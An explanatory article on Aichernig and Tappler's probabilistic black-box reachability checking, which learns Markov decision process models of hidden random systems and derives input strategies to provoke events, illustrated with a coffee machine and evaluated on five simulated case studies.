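# Bernhard Aichernig and Martin Tappler's probabilistic black-box reachability checking

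## The problem of testing a hidden system that behaves partly at random

Probabilistic black-box reachability checking tests software whose inner workings are hidden and whose responses depend partly on chance. The tester names an event, such as a crash, and the method looks for the way of choosing inputs that makes this event most likely. It learns a model of the system from test runs, uses the model to compute promising inputs, tries them on the real system and improves the model with the new runs.

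Bernhard Aichernig specializes in formal methods, which use mathematical models to check software. He worked at Graz University of Technology until April 2025 and now leads an institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz, according to his *CV* (2025). Martin Tappler developed the method with Aichernig in Graz and is now a postdoctoral researcher at TU Wien Informatics.

Aichernig and Tappler (2017) presented the method in *Probabilistic Black-Box Reachability Checking* at the Runtime Verification conference in Seattle, and published a fuller account under the same title in *Formal Methods in System Design* (2019). In the conference paper, they tried the method on a slot machine and two network protocols. The journal version adds two case studies, a robot on a grid and a consensus protocol, and a statistical test that ends the search once successive rounds produce much the same answer. The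 implementation also changed between the two papers, so some measurements differ.

At first, the tester knows only which inputs the system accepts, and must learn its possible outputs, internal states and probabilities by testing it. The system's random behavior makes this harder. For example, a server might crash one time in ten when it confirms a particular request, but a tester who sends random messages might still almost never see the crash, because random messages seldom get the server to confirm anything.

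### A coffee machine that sometimes resets

Aichernig and Tappler illustrate the problem with a faulty coffee machine that takes two inputs, a coin and a press of the button. It should serve coffee after a coin and then the button, but does so only with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it resets instead, and the customer loses the coin and must start again. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, use the same machine with a failure probability of 0.2 and specify that a reset brings back the initial output.

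A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs and outputs from one test run. It starts with the output the system shows before any input, and then inputs and outputs alternate. Two tests of the coffee machine with the same two inputs can produce different traces, one ending in coffee and the other in the initial output.

The mathematical model for such a system is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has finite sets of states, inputs and outputs, and one of the states is the initial state. A transition function gives a probability distribution over the next state for every state and input, and a labelling function gives each state's output. The coffee machine needs three states: waiting, coin accepted and coffee served. The tester chooses each input, and the next state is then drawn at random from the corresponding distribution. The tester's choice has no probabilities attached until someone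 fixes a rule for making it.

A strategy, which Aichernig and Tappler call a scheduler, is a rule for picking the next input. Formally, it is a function from the path so far (the states visited and the inputs given) to a probability distribution over inputs, so its choices may be random. Once the strategy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process driven by chance alone, and every run of a given length has a definite probability. This is the product, over all steps of the run, of the probability that the strategy picks the input and the probability that the system then makes the move.

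The best strategy for getting coffee is to insert a coin, which the machine always accepts, and then press the button, which works nine times in ten. This gives a 0.9 probability of coffee. A tester who picks between the two inputs at random, with equal chances, makes the right choice half the time at each step, so the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225.

The bounded reachability problem is to find the highest probability with which any strategy can make the output satisfy a chosen condition in less than *k* steps. Since the initial output counts as step zero, "less than three steps" leaves room for two inputs, and the highest probability of getting coffee is 0.9. A third input does not help, because a customer whose coin has just vanished needs two more inputs to try again. Four inputs allow a second attempt, which raises the probability to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. In general, 2*m*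 inputs allow *m* attempts and give a probability of 1 − 0.1^*m*.

For this machine, a fixed list of inputs (coin, button, coin, button) does as well as any other rule, because inputs after the coffee arrives don't affect the result. In larger systems, the right next input often depends on which random response has just come back, and a list written in advance cannot take that into account. It can also depend on how many steps are left, because a slow but reliable route to the event is useless when only two inputs remain. The method therefore has to produce a strategy rather than the sequence of inputs that ordinary testing would produce.

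The bound *k* is there because every test has to end. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the problem of having no bound with repeated tosses of an unknown coin. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 if it has none, but no finite run of tails can distinguish the two cases. With a bound, each sufficiently long test gives a yes or no.

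### Why existing tools fell short

The problem would be easy if the tester had a correct diagram of the coffee machine. Model checking automatically analyses a model to decide whether a property holds in it. Its probabilistic form takes an MDP and computes both the highest probability of an event and a strategy that achieves that probability. But models are often absent or incomplete in practice, as Aichernig, Mostowski, Tappler and colleagues observe in their survey *Model Learning and Model-Based Testing*. An MDP requires even more information than an ordinary state diagram because it must also include the probabilities.

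*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) gave a way to do model checking without a model, and it directly inspired Aichernig and Tappler's work. Its intended user is a customer who must run acceptance tests on, for example, a telephone switch with millions of lines of code, and wants to know whether call waiting works. The customer has no access to the design, and could not realistically extract the relevant code even with access.

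Black-box checking works in a loop. A learning algorithm sends inputs to the system and builds a state diagram from the responses. A model checker then searches the diagram for a sequence of inputs that leads to a violation of the specification. If it finds one, the tester runs that sequence on the real system. If the system violates the specification as predicted, the tester has found a bug. If it responds differently, the diagram was wrong, and the learner uses the discrepancy to correct it. If the model checker finds no violation, further tests compare the diagram with the system, and the learner uses any mismatch to correct the diagram.

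The loop works well where it applies. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, ran it on 77 models of real protocol implementations and controllers. When the learner could recover the full model, checking every intermediate model found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed to check only the finished one. On a set of hard industrial benchmarks where the full model could not be learned, the loop still found 94% of the violations. An unfinished model can evidently guide tests towards a bug, and Aichernig and Tappler rely on the same idea.

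But all 77 models are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Peled and colleagues assume this, and the loop depends on it. Suppose the learned diagram predicts coffee after a coin and the button, but the machine resets. This would prove the diagram wrong if the machine were deterministic, but the real machine behaves partly at random, so the diagram may be right about the usual case. A learner that changes the prediction to a reset will then be contradicted on the next run. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, attribute the restriction to the kind of model the loop learns, which cannot represent probabilities. Testing a random system also means finding out how likely a strategy is to cause a crash. One run can prove that a crash is possible, but estimating its probability takes many.

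Peled and colleagues consider a "combination lock", a system with *n* states that reaches its last state only after one particular sequence of *n* − 1 inputs and returns to the start after a wrong input. With *p* possible inputs, a tester who wants to be certain of finding the sequence needs on the order of *p*^(*n*−1) moves, or about a million for ten inputs and seven states. A combination lock is also an MDP whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the bound holds for random systems too, and no method can guarantee finding the best strategy for every hidden system in a reasonable number of moves. Testers have to hope that real systems reveal more than locks do, with outputs that show when a test is making progress.

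Statistical model checking needs no diagram. One runs the system many times, counts how often the event occurs and reports the fraction with a margin of error. This suits Markov chains, where there are no inputs to choose and each run is a fair sample. When there are inputs to choose, the standard technique does not show which ones to pick. With two random inputs to the coffee machine, it would give a result close to 0.225, which is correct for random inputs but does not show that 0.9 is possible. The overview *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) lists this among the field's open problems, because the algorithms did not apply to systems that mix chance with free choices, and describes extending them as crucial for security and networking protocols.

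Researchers extended them before 2017. Some sampled large numbers of candidate strategies at random, and others found strategies by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. Shijubo and colleagues point out that these methods need to observe the current state of the system. A hidden system shows only its outputs, and the same output, such as an acknowledgement, may appear in dozens of different states. Kueffner and colleagues' 2026 technique, which needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art, also assumes that the tester sees which state the system enters after each input.

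In 2017, some tools could learn a hidden system but could not handle random behaviour. Others could estimate probabilities but either did not control the inputs or needed access to the system's states. Aichernig and Tappler kept the loop of black-box checking but replaced its components with IOAlergia, an algorithm that learns MDPs from traces, and PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Their method handles only bounded reachability, which they describe as a first step, whereas black-box checking can handle general properties, including ones about behaviour that never ends.

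### What the method assumes about the system

Aichernig and Tappler assume that the system under test behaves like an MDP with finitely many states, but the number of states need not be known. Peled and colleagues assume a known upper limit, although they add that their algorithms can run without one, in which case the guarantees depend on the time spent. An MDP also has fixed probabilities, so a device that fails more often as it heats up would fit only if its states included the temperature.

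The tester must be able to reset the system reliably, so that every test starts from the same initial state. In practice, the reset is done by a test adapter, software that also translates the method's abstract inputs into real messages for the system and returns the responses. Resetting a server that keeps data from earlier sessions may take more work than resetting a coffee machine, and an incomplete reset would mix traces from different initial states.

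The system must also accept every input in every state, so that the method can try any input at any time. It may ignore an input or answer with an error message, but it may not block. In the setting of Peled and colleagues, by contrast, an input may be unavailable, and the tester finds this out by trying it.

The remaining assumption, and the least obvious, is that the current state, the input and the output that follows together determine the next state. Aichernig and Tappler call an MDP with this property deterministic, though it can still respond at random. It cannot choose at random between two next states that produce the same output. The coffee machine meets this condition because after the button is pressed it either serves coffee or shows its initial output, and each output belongs to one possible next state. A machine that sometimes kept the customer's credit when it reset, but showed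 the same initial output either way, would violate the assumption. Two identical traces could then end in different states, only one of which could lead to coffee at the next button press. Under the assumption, every trace leads to exactly one state, so a learner that sees only inputs and outputs has a chance of reconstructing the states behind them.

### Provoking failures on purpose

Aichernig and Tappler propose using the method to stress-test systems with random failures. It would generate a strategy that provokes the failure as often as possible, which engineers could use to study a fault that otherwise appears only occasionally and is hard to reproduce. Shijubo and colleagues give the example of a network of small devices whose communication sometimes breaks down because of an unstable wireless link, a software bug or a poor power supply.

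For some purposes, the tester does not need the best strategy. A requirement may state that the probability of an error must stay below a certain limit. If the tester finds any strategy that raises the real system's error probability above that limit, and repeats the test often enough to rule out luck, the system has failed the requirement. If the tester finds no such strategy, the system may still violate the requirement, because the search may have missed one.

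The event can also be a desirable outcome, as it is in three of the five case studies in the 2019 paper. The same calculation that finds the surest way to crash a server can find the surest way to get a robot to its goal over ground where it sometimes slips.

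## How the method learns a model and steers its tests

The method starts with a batch of tests in which every input is equally likely at every step. Then, in each round, it learns a new model from all the traces collected so far and runs another batch of tests.

The user sets the number of tests in a batch and the maximum number of rounds. For a given total number of tests, more rounds let the method adjust its testing more often but take more computing time. Aichernig and Tappler found that 50 to 200 rounds gave reasonable accuracy in an acceptable computing time.

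Each test has at least *k* − 1 inputs, which is enough to tell whether the event occurs in fewer than *k* steps. The test then stops with a fixed probability before each further input. If *k* is 5 and this probability is 0.025, the average test has 43 inputs. An event that occurs after the deadline does not count as a success, but it still gives the learning algorithm evidence about what leads to the event.

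### Building a model from the traces

IOAlergia takes the traces and a number ε, which controls how readily it merges states, and returns an MDP. Mao, Chen and colleagues created it in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) by adding inputs to Alergia, an older algorithm that learned from outputs alone.

The algorithm first arranges the traces in a tree. The root stands for the initial output, and traces that begin the same way share a path until they differ. Each branch has a count of the traces that followed it. Suppose the tester runs 400 random tests of the coffee machine with two inputs each. About 200 begin with a coin, and in about 100 of those the button comes next. If 90 of these end in coffee and 10 in a reset, the branch counts give estimated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

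The tree is already an MDP, but it covers only tested sequences. It also gives the machine a new state after a reset, although the machine is ready for a coin, just as it was at the start. IOAlergia can correct this by merging the node after the reset with the root. The branch then leads back to the root, so the model can predict what will happen after the second or tenth coin from what happened after the first.

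To decide which nodes to merge, IOAlergia keeps a list of confirmed states, which at first contains only the root. It takes a node directly below a confirmed state and compares it with the confirmed states in turn. If it finds a match, it merges the two, together with everything below them, and adds up their counts. Otherwise, the node becomes a confirmed state. When no nodes are left to compare, the algorithm turns the counts into probabilities.

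Two nodes match if they have the same output, they produce outputs with similar frequencies after each input, and all corresponding nodes below them match too. The last condition matters because two states can respond alike to the next input but differently to the one after it.

The comparison of frequencies is a statistical test. Suppose the tests tried an input *n*₁ times at one node and *n*₂ times at the other, and a certain output followed *f*₁ and *f*₂ times. The frequencies count as similar if

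|*f*₁/*n*₁ − *f*₂/*n*₂| < (√(1/*n*₁) + √(1/*n*₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε)).

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deterministic Probabilistic Automata from a Model Checking Perspective*, give the same formula as the 2012 paper but allow ε up to 2 instead of 1. At ε = 2, the logarithm is zero, so even identical frequencies fail the test.

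Aichernig and Tappler set ε to 0.5. Suppose pressing the button produced coffee 90% of the time at one node and 70% at another, a difference of 0.2. The nodes would pass the test with 10 observations each, when the permitted difference is 0.53, but fail with 100 each, when it is 0.17. The test needs about 70 observations at each node to detect a difference of 0.2, and about four times as many to detect a difference of 0.1.

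A lack of data therefore makes two nodes more likely to merge. If the tests never tried an input at one of the nodes, the formula does not apply and the pair passes automatically. Very small counts have the same effect, so nodes near the ends of the tree merge easily because few traces reach them.

Rare failures can disappear in this way. Suppose an input crashed the system 10 times out of 100 at one node and never in 100 attempts at another. The difference of 0.1 is small enough for the nodes to pass the test, and if nothing else separates them, the merged state has a crash probability of 5%. The model no longer shows that one situation is dangerous and the other may be safe. The test would need about 280 observations at each node to keep them apart. Tappler and colleagues use the same formula in their later learning algorithm but add a rule that, given enough data, treats two situations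 as different if an output has followed one and never the other.

The order of comparisons can also affect the model. With 100 observations each, a node with a frequency of 0.75 matches both a node with 0.9 and one with 0.6, but those two do not match each other. IOAlergia merges the middle node with whichever confirmed state comes first in the alphabetical order of the traces, which is unrelated to how the system works. The later algorithm by Tappler and colleagues resolves the same ambiguity by choosing the candidate with the most observations.

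### Why the method merges cautiously

A smaller ε permits larger differences, so more nodes merge and the model shrinks. Lowering ε to 0.05 raises the permitted difference for 100 observations at each node from 0.17 to 0.27. The nodes with coffee frequencies of 90% and 70% would then merge, and separating them would take about 185 observations at each node instead of 70.

Aichernig and Tappler set ε to 0.5 because they found that their method benefits from fewer merges and larger models. Experiments by Mao and colleagues in 2016 support this. Mao's group learned models of a simulated 103-state slot machine from a million observed symbols. The model had 133 states with ε at 0.5 and 80 states with ε at 0.01. They compared the probabilities of 61 properties in each model with the true values. The average error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.0048 for the larger model and 0.013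 for the smaller one.

Aichernig and Tappler explain that a model with too few states usually cannot behave exactly like the real system, while one with too many still can, because several of its states can represent the same real state. But larger models were not always more accurate. For a group of difficult questions about how long a game could last, small values of ε gave the most accurate models of this machine. Aichernig and Tappler conclude that IOAlergia is fairly robust to the exact choice of ε.

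Extra states also have a drawback, because they leave less data for each estimate. The incremental approach can partly make up for this by collecting more data in later rounds along the routes that matter for the event.

### Inputs that no test has tried

Even after many tests, some inputs may never have been tried in some states. An MDP must specify a response to every input, so Aichernig and Tappler add a state labelled "dontKnow". Each untried input leads to this state, which has no transitions to other states.

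In the model, the event can never occur after the system enters this state. Trying an unknown input therefore doesn't help a strategy maximise the probability of the event, even if that input is the quickest way to crash the real system. Only the random part of later sampling can reveal this.

To handle missing knowledge, Tappler and colleagues' later algorithm adds a similar state, labelled "chaos", but also sends inputs with too few observations to it. As long as the model contains a route to this state, the algorithm runs further tests on the rarely seen sequences.

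### Computing a strategy with a deadline

PRISM can produce strategies only for questions without a step limit. Aichernig and Tappler therefore build the limit into the model with a step counter. The counter starts at 0, goes up by one with each input and stops at *k*. PRISM then looks for a strategy that maximises the probability of ever reaching a state where the event holds and the counter is below *k*.

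Each state of the enlarged model combines an original state with a counter value, so every original state has *k* + 1 copies, though the system cannot reach all of them. For the coffee machine with *k* = 3, the system starts in (waiting, 0), and inserting a coin takes it to (coin accepted, 1). Pressing the button then leads to (coffee served, 2) with probability 0.9, which is a success, or to (waiting, 2) with probability 0.1. From there, any input raises the counter to 3, and the deadline has passed.

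The best strategy follows from working backwards from the deadline. Let *V*(*q*, *t*) be the highest probability of success from state *q* when the counter is at *t*. It is 0 if *t* = *k*, and 1 if the event holds in *q* and *t* is below *k*. Otherwise, it is the maximum over all inputs *i* of

Σ δ(*q*, *i*)(*q*′) · *V*(*q*′, *t* + 1),

where δ(*q*, *i*)(*q*′) is the probability that input *i* leads from *q* to *q*′, and the sum runs over all possible next states *q*′. For the coffee machine with *k* = 5, *V*(waiting, 2) is 0.9, so *V*(coin accepted, 1) is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, which gives the 0.99 already found for two attempts.

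The resulting strategy is a table that gives one input for each combination of state and counter value that the model can reach when every input follows the strategy. If a random input takes a test to any other combination, the table has no entry for it.

### Why a wrong model can still give a good strategy

Aichernig and Tappler use PRISM mainly for the strategy and ignore the probability it reports, because it is calculated from the learned model and may be far from the true value. The strategy can still be good, because it depends only on which input looks best in each state. For example, if the learned model puts the chance of coffee after a coin and the button at 0.6 when it is really 0.9, PRISM will report the wrong probability, but inserting a coin and pressing the button is still the best plan.

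Errors do harm when they change which option looks best. A 2012 experiment by Mao and colleagues includes both harmful and harmless errors. It used a slot machine with three reels, and the player chose which one to spin. In one version, the second reel had two kinds of bar symbol that looked the same but changed the odds on the other reels. This violated the assumption that the output reveals the next state, and the learned models could not tell the two kinds apart.

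The true chance of getting three bars on the next spin was 0.30 with bars on the first two reels and the third still to spin, but only 0.04 with bars on the first and third reels and the second still to spin. The model of the game with four spins gave 0.071 and 0.055, so the first position still looked better. The model of the game with six spins gave 0.036 and 0.066, reversing the order, so a strategy choosing between these positions would have chosen the wrong one.

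### Testing with the strategy

The next step uses the strategy and the learned model to test the real system, which produces a new batch of traces. Each test starts by resetting the system and placing the model in its initial state. The method then repeatedly chooses an input, sends it to the system, records the output and moves the model to the next state that has this output. It must track the model's state because the strategy is defined for the model, and the real system's state is hidden.

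The method usually follows the strategy, but with probability p_rand it picks an input at random. It also picks at random when the strategy gives no input for the current situation. This can happen when an earlier random input has led to a state outside the strategy's table, or when the real system has produced an output that is impossible in the model, so that the system can no longer be matched to a model state.

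Deliberate random inputs are necessary because the first strategies come from poor models. If the method always followed them, it would keep collecting data on the same routes and might never find a better one. Aichernig and Tappler therefore start with many random inputs and reduce their share over time. In most of their experiments, p_rand starts at 0.75 and is multiplied by 0.95 in each new round. The table shows the effect on tests with seven inputs, excluding the random inputs used when the strategy doesn't specify an input.

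| Round | p_rand | Average number of random inputs | Share of tests with no random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 0.006% |
| 50 | 0.061 | 0.43 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.0047 | 0.03 | 97% |

In the first round, hardly any test follows the strategy from start to finish. By round 100, almost all do, and the method mostly gathers more data on routes it already knows. The values of p_rand over all rounds add up to 0.75 / (1 − 0.95) = 15, so however long the search continues, the deliberate random inputs will on average amount to no more than those in 15 fully random batches. This limit matters for whether the method converges to the best strategy. A slower decrease in p_rand allows more exploration. With the factor of 0.975 that Aichernig and Tappler used for the robot, p_rand is still 0.061 in round 100.

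Aichernig and Tappler also tried collecting half of the traces with purely random tests throughout the search. This helped in a few cases, but gradually shifting from random to directed testing generally gave better results for the same number of tests.

Directed testing makes some inputs much more common than others in the traces. This does not in itself distort the estimated probabilities, because IOAlergia calculates the frequency of each output separately for each input. If the tests press the button a thousand times and insert a coin only ten times, the estimate for the button is more precise.

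### Deciding when to stop

The search ends after a maximum number of rounds, which is hard to choose well for an unfamiliar system. The 2019 version can stop earlier if successive strategies choose nearly the same inputs. Each time the current strategy chooses an input during a test, the method records whether the previous round's strategy would have chosen the same one, so the comparison requires no extra tests.

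A statistical test then checks, at a confidence level of 99%, whether the true rate of agreement is above 99% (an error bound of 0.01). With an exact binomial test, for example, a round would need at least 459 comparisons to pass, even if the strategies agreed every time. The search stops after six consecutive rounds pass. Early rounds contain fewer comparisons because most of their inputs are random, so the search is less likely to stop while it is still exploring widely. After the search stops, the method scores the latest strategy with new tests on the real system.

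As random inputs become rare, the method finds fewer new routes, so successive strategies tend to agree whether or not they have found the best route. Aichernig and Tappler call this check for agreement a heuristic and warn that it can stop the search too early.

The check can also fail to stop a search that has already succeeded. In the consensus protocol, the strategy chooses which of two identical processes moves next, and it makes no difference which goes first. Small changes in the learned probabilities can make one process look slightly better in one round and the other in the next. If a test has 13 inputs and the strategies from the two rounds disagree only about the first, they agree on 92% of the inputs, well below the required 99%. The search then continues, even though both strategies may be optimal. The check rarely stopped the search early in this case study, so Aichernig and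 Tappler left its results out.

They suggest always choosing the alphabetically first input when several are equally good. This would help only if the inputs had exactly the same value in the learned model. The model's probabilities come from a limited number of random observations, so two inputs that are equally good in the real system will often have slightly different values.

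## Five case studies and what they showed

### Scoring a strategy on the real system

When the search ends, the method scores its final strategy by statistical model checking on the real system. It runs the strategy without deliberate random inputs, and the score is the fraction of runs in which the event occurs before the deadline.

Aichernig and Tappler set the number of runs with a Chernoff bound, which limits how often an observed fraction can stray far from the true probability. After *n* runs, the chance that the score is wrong by ε or more is at most δ = 2e^(−2*n*ε²). Solving for *n* gives

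*n* = ⌈(ln 2 − ln δ) / (2ε²)⌉.

They choose an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 99%, so ε and δ are both 0.01. The numerator is 0.693 + 4.605 = 5.298 and the denominator is 0.0002, which gives 26,492 runs after rounding up. Halving the error to 0.005 would take 105,967 runs, but raising the confidence to 99.9% would take only 38,005. The formula does not depend on the size of the system.

The bound is also conservative. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) traces it to a 1959 proof by Okamoto and describes an alternative, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed from exact binomial probabilities. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this interval always lies inside the one from the bound. By the usual normal approximation, about 16,600 runs would give the same accuracy even when the true probability is one half, which is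 the hardest case.

The best possible strategy must do at least as well as the one tested, so with 99% confidence, the highest achievable probability is at least the score minus 0.01. If a requirement caps the crash probability at 0.5, a score of 0.52 almost certainly reveals a violation. A score of 0.30 does not prove the system safe, and more scoring runs would not help, since they only measure the same strategy more precisely.

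### The five systems

Aichernig and Tappler tested the method on five simulated systems. They hid the complete model of each system from the method and used it to generate the system's responses and to compute the best possible result with PRISM. The highest possible probabilities in the table come from Shijubo and colleagues, who computed them for the same benchmarks. The last column is the number of rounds times the number of tests in a batch.

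| System | States | Event | Step limit *k* | Highest possible probability | Tests for learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | 471 | Rarest prize | 8, 14 | 0.332, 0.499 | 100,000 |
| MQTT broker | 63 | Crash | 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 | 0.344, 0.522, 0.651, 0.746, 0.815 | 6,000 |
| TCP server | 157 | Crash | 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 | 0.190, 0.410, 0.570, 0.686, 0.771 | 30,000 |
| Robot on a grid | 35 | Reaching the goal | 10 | 0.618 | 75,000 |
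| Consensus protocol | 272 | Both processes decide | 14, 20 | 0.125, 0.250 | 25,000 |

Aichernig and Tappler ran every experiment 20 times with different random seeds and compared the incremental approach with a single-pass approach and random testing. The single-pass approach learned one model from the same number of tests, all of them random, and computed one strategy from it. Random testing chose every input at random. The Java code is public, and the MaRDI portal's *prob-black-reach* entry links to it.

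A strategy counts as near-optimal if its score is within 0.01 of the highest possible probability. Since the score can be wrong by 0.01, the strategy's true probability may be up to 0.02 below the maximum. For every system and step limit, at least one of the 20 incremental runs produced a near-optimal strategy, and in most cases the median run did too.

### Winning at the slot machine

The slot machine comes from Mao and colleagues, whose 2012 version had five symbols on each reel. Aichernig and Tappler built a simpler one with two, apple and bar. The three reels start blank. The player has five spins and chooses which reel to spin each time. Bars become less likely as the game goes on. A fourth input either ends the game or grants two extra spins, with equal probability, but the player can never have more than five spins left. The rarest prize requires bars on all three reels when the game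 ends.

Random testing won this prize in fewer than 8 steps with a probability of about 0.012, and in fewer than 14 steps with a probability of 0.019. The best strategies win more than 25 times as often. The single-pass approach did far better than random testing but never came within 0.01 of the optimal probability at either limit. Some runs of the incremental approach came that close at each limit, though fewer did at the longer one.

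The stopping check also worked most clearly on the slot machine. The search ended after about 72 of the 100 rounds on average, and the scores barely changed. One run at the shorter limit never met the stopping condition and used all 100 rounds.

### Crashing two network protocols

The next two systems are closer to the method's intended use. MQTT is a messaging protocol common among small connected devices, in which a server called a broker passes messages between clients. TCP is the protocol most internet connections use. Earlier research had produced state diagrams of EMQ, an MQTT broker, and of the TCP server in the Ubuntu operating system by learning from tests of the actual software.

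The diagrams were deterministic, so Aichernig and Tappler added the crashes themselves, replacing each of certainQ responses with a crash at a fixed probability. After a crash, the system usually returns to its initial state at the next input. In the MQTT broker, there is a 0.1 probability that a crash replaces the acknowledgement the second client receives when it connects or subscribes to a topic. In the TCP server, the stated probability is 0.05, and the crash replaces an acknowledgement that advances both of the connection's message counters.

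The case studies therefore test whether the method can reach a planted fault through the logic of real protocols, but they do not show it finding a fault in real software. The planted crashes also occur fairly often when the relevant response is due. A crash that replaced one acknowledgement in ten thousand would take far more tests to detect.

For the MQTT broker, the best strategy has a 10% chance of causing a crash with every input, starting with the first. It could do this by connecting the second client and then subscribing it repeatedly. A limit of fewer than 5 steps allows four inputs, so the highest possible probability of at least one crash is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. A limit of fewer than 11 steps allows ten inputs, which raises the probability to 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651. A tester who does not know the protocol has nine inputs to choose from at each step and must discover this strategy.

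Random testing crashed the broker fairly often, and the single-pass approach was sometimes only slightly better. The incremental approach usually came close to the optimum but occasionally fell well short of it. One of its strategies scored only about 0.46 with a limit of 8, when 0.522 was possible. Aichernig and Tappler therefore advise running the whole search several times and discarding the strategies that score poorly.

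The highest of 20 scores, which this advice relies on, is more likely than a single score to be too high by chance. The probability that at least one of the 20 is too high by 0.01 or more can be as much as 10%, compared with 0.5% for one strategy. A tester who wants to use the highest score as evidence against a requirement should score that strategy again with new runs.

For MQTT, the stopping check usually showed that the strategies were still changing after the 60 rounds Aichernig and Tappler had planned. They raised the maximum to 240, and the search then stopped after an average of 72 rounds for a limit of 5 and 80 rounds for a limit of 17. The additional rounds made the results more reliable at two of the five limits.

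On the TCP server, random testing had a probability below 0.01 of causing a crash at every limit, while the best strategy reaches 0.771 with a limit of 17. Both learning approaches found near-optimal strategies at all five limits, but the incremental approach did so much more reliably, and its advantage was larger than on the MQTT broker.

The optimal values suggest why random testing did so badly. They match 1 − 0.9^(*k*−3), which means that the first two inputs can't cause a crash and each later one has a 0.1 chance. The tester must get through a short opening sequence, choosing among twelve possible inputs, before any crash can happen. The values also conflict with the stated crash probability of 0.05. At that rate, four inputs could cause a crash with a probability of at most 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185, but Shijubo and colleagues computed an optimum of 0.190. The crash probability seems to have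 been 0.1, at least in the version they used.

### Running the strategy or trusting the model

A tester could skip the 26,492 scoring runs by accepting the probability that PRISM computes from the learned model. Aichernig and Tappler compared that probability with the estimate from the runs. On the slot machine, the computed chance of winning was far too high at both limits when the model came from the single-pass approach. With the incremental approach, it never exceeded the true maximum by more than 0.01.

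On the MQTT broker, however, even the incremental approach produced models that overestimated the highest crash probability. With a limit of 11, one model gave 0.724 when the true value was 0.651. With a limit of 5, another gave 0.373 instead of 0.344.

Small errors are enough to cause this. A model in which each input crashed the broker with probability 0.121 instead of 0.1 would give a crash probability of 0.724 after ten inputs. PRISM also selects the inputs with the highest crash probabilities in the model, so it favours those that happened to cause more crashes than usual during testing. If a requirement allowed a crash probability of up to 0.7, a tester who trusted this model would wrongly conclude that the broker had failed. Running the strategy on the broker would almost certainly have prevented the mistake, because no strategy can exceed 0.651 on the real broker.

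Learned models can also underestimate the probability of reaching a goal. Tappler and colleagues ran IOAlergia on about 388,000 random traces of the robot on the grid, using a setting that merged states more readily than the one in the case studies. In the learned model, the highest probability of reaching the goal within 11 moves was 0.23, while the true value was 0.96. A low probability in a learned model therefore doesn't prove that a system is safe.

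### Guiding a robot over slippery ground

The robot starts in one corner of a walled grid and must reach a fixed goal. It can move in four directions, but it observes only the type of ground it is on, whether it has hit a wall and whether it has arrived, so many places look the same to it. A move onto concrete always succeeds. A move onto other ground may land the robot on a tile next to the intended one, with a probability of 0.2 for grass, 0.25 for sand and 0.4 for mud.

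Walls force the robot to begin with three moves to the east. A random tester starts this way only once in 64 tests, and then has six moves left to cross the rest of the grid. Random testing failed to reach the goal in time. The single-pass approach had the same problem, because its random tests covered little beyond the area around the start. The incremental approach used its early models to explore further towards the goal and found near-optimal strategies.

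The grid is small, but the deadline makes the task harder. With nine moves, the best strategy succeeds with a probability of 0.618. The 0.96 that Tappler and colleagues report is for eleven moves, and the two spare moves are often enough to recover from a slip.

Aichernig and Tappler also scored the strategies from every round of this experiment. Good strategies appeared earlier than they had expected, even though the first model was based on only 500 random tests. The scores from the 20 runs then moved closer together, but the lowest was still fluctuating after 150 rounds, so a search that has been doing well can end on a poor strategy.

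### Getting two processes to agree

The last system is a protocol by Aspnes and Herlihy that lets independent processes agree on a value by flipping coins. Aichernig and Tappler used a version with two processes that share a counter starting at 6. Each process flips its own coin, lowers the counter for tails or raises it for heads, and then reads the counter. It settles on the first value if the counter is at 2 or below and on the second if it is at 10 or above. Otherwise, it flips again. The tester chooses only which process takes the next step.

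The counter has to move by four, which takes at least four flips. Each flip comes with two further steps, so the protocol needs at least 12 steps. A limit of 14 steps leaves no time for a fifth flip, so all four coins must land the same way, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. A limit of 20 steps leaves time for six flips and raises the probability to 0.25.

The strategy cannot influence the coins, but it can waste steps, for example by running one process alone until that process decides. This takes at least 12 steps, and the other process then needs at least three more, which exceeds the limit of 14. A good strategy makes each process wait to read the counter until the other has moved it far enough.

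The tester must also be able to see the coins. Suppose the aim is to bring the counter from 6 to 5 within four steps. If the first process flips heads, the tester can leave it waiting and let the second process flip. This succeeds unless both coins show heads, so the probability of success is 0.75. A tester who could not see the coins would have to guess which process to move, and could achieve a probability of only 0.5.

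In this case study, the single-pass approach sometimes did worse than random testing. With a limit of 14, three of its 20 strategies scored zero, although more than a quarter were near-optimal. With a limit of 20, two scored below random testing and none was near-optimal. Random tests rarely reach the end of the protocol, so a model learned from them is least accurate there, where accuracy matters most. A strategy based on such a model may make the same fatal mistake in every run, while a random tester sometimes chooses correctly by luck.

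The incremental approach found near-optimal strategies in three quarters of its runs with a limit of 14, but in only a little over a quarter with a limit of 20, its weakest result in the five case studies. The result at the longer limit still shows the value of directed testing, because both approaches used the same number of tests and only the incremental one found any near-optimal strategies.

### The cost of learning in rounds

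For the TCP server with a limit of 17, the incremental approach averaged 728.6 seconds of computing and the single-pass approach averaged 24.7 seconds. These times, measured on a laptop, cover only learning and planning because simulated tests take almost no time.

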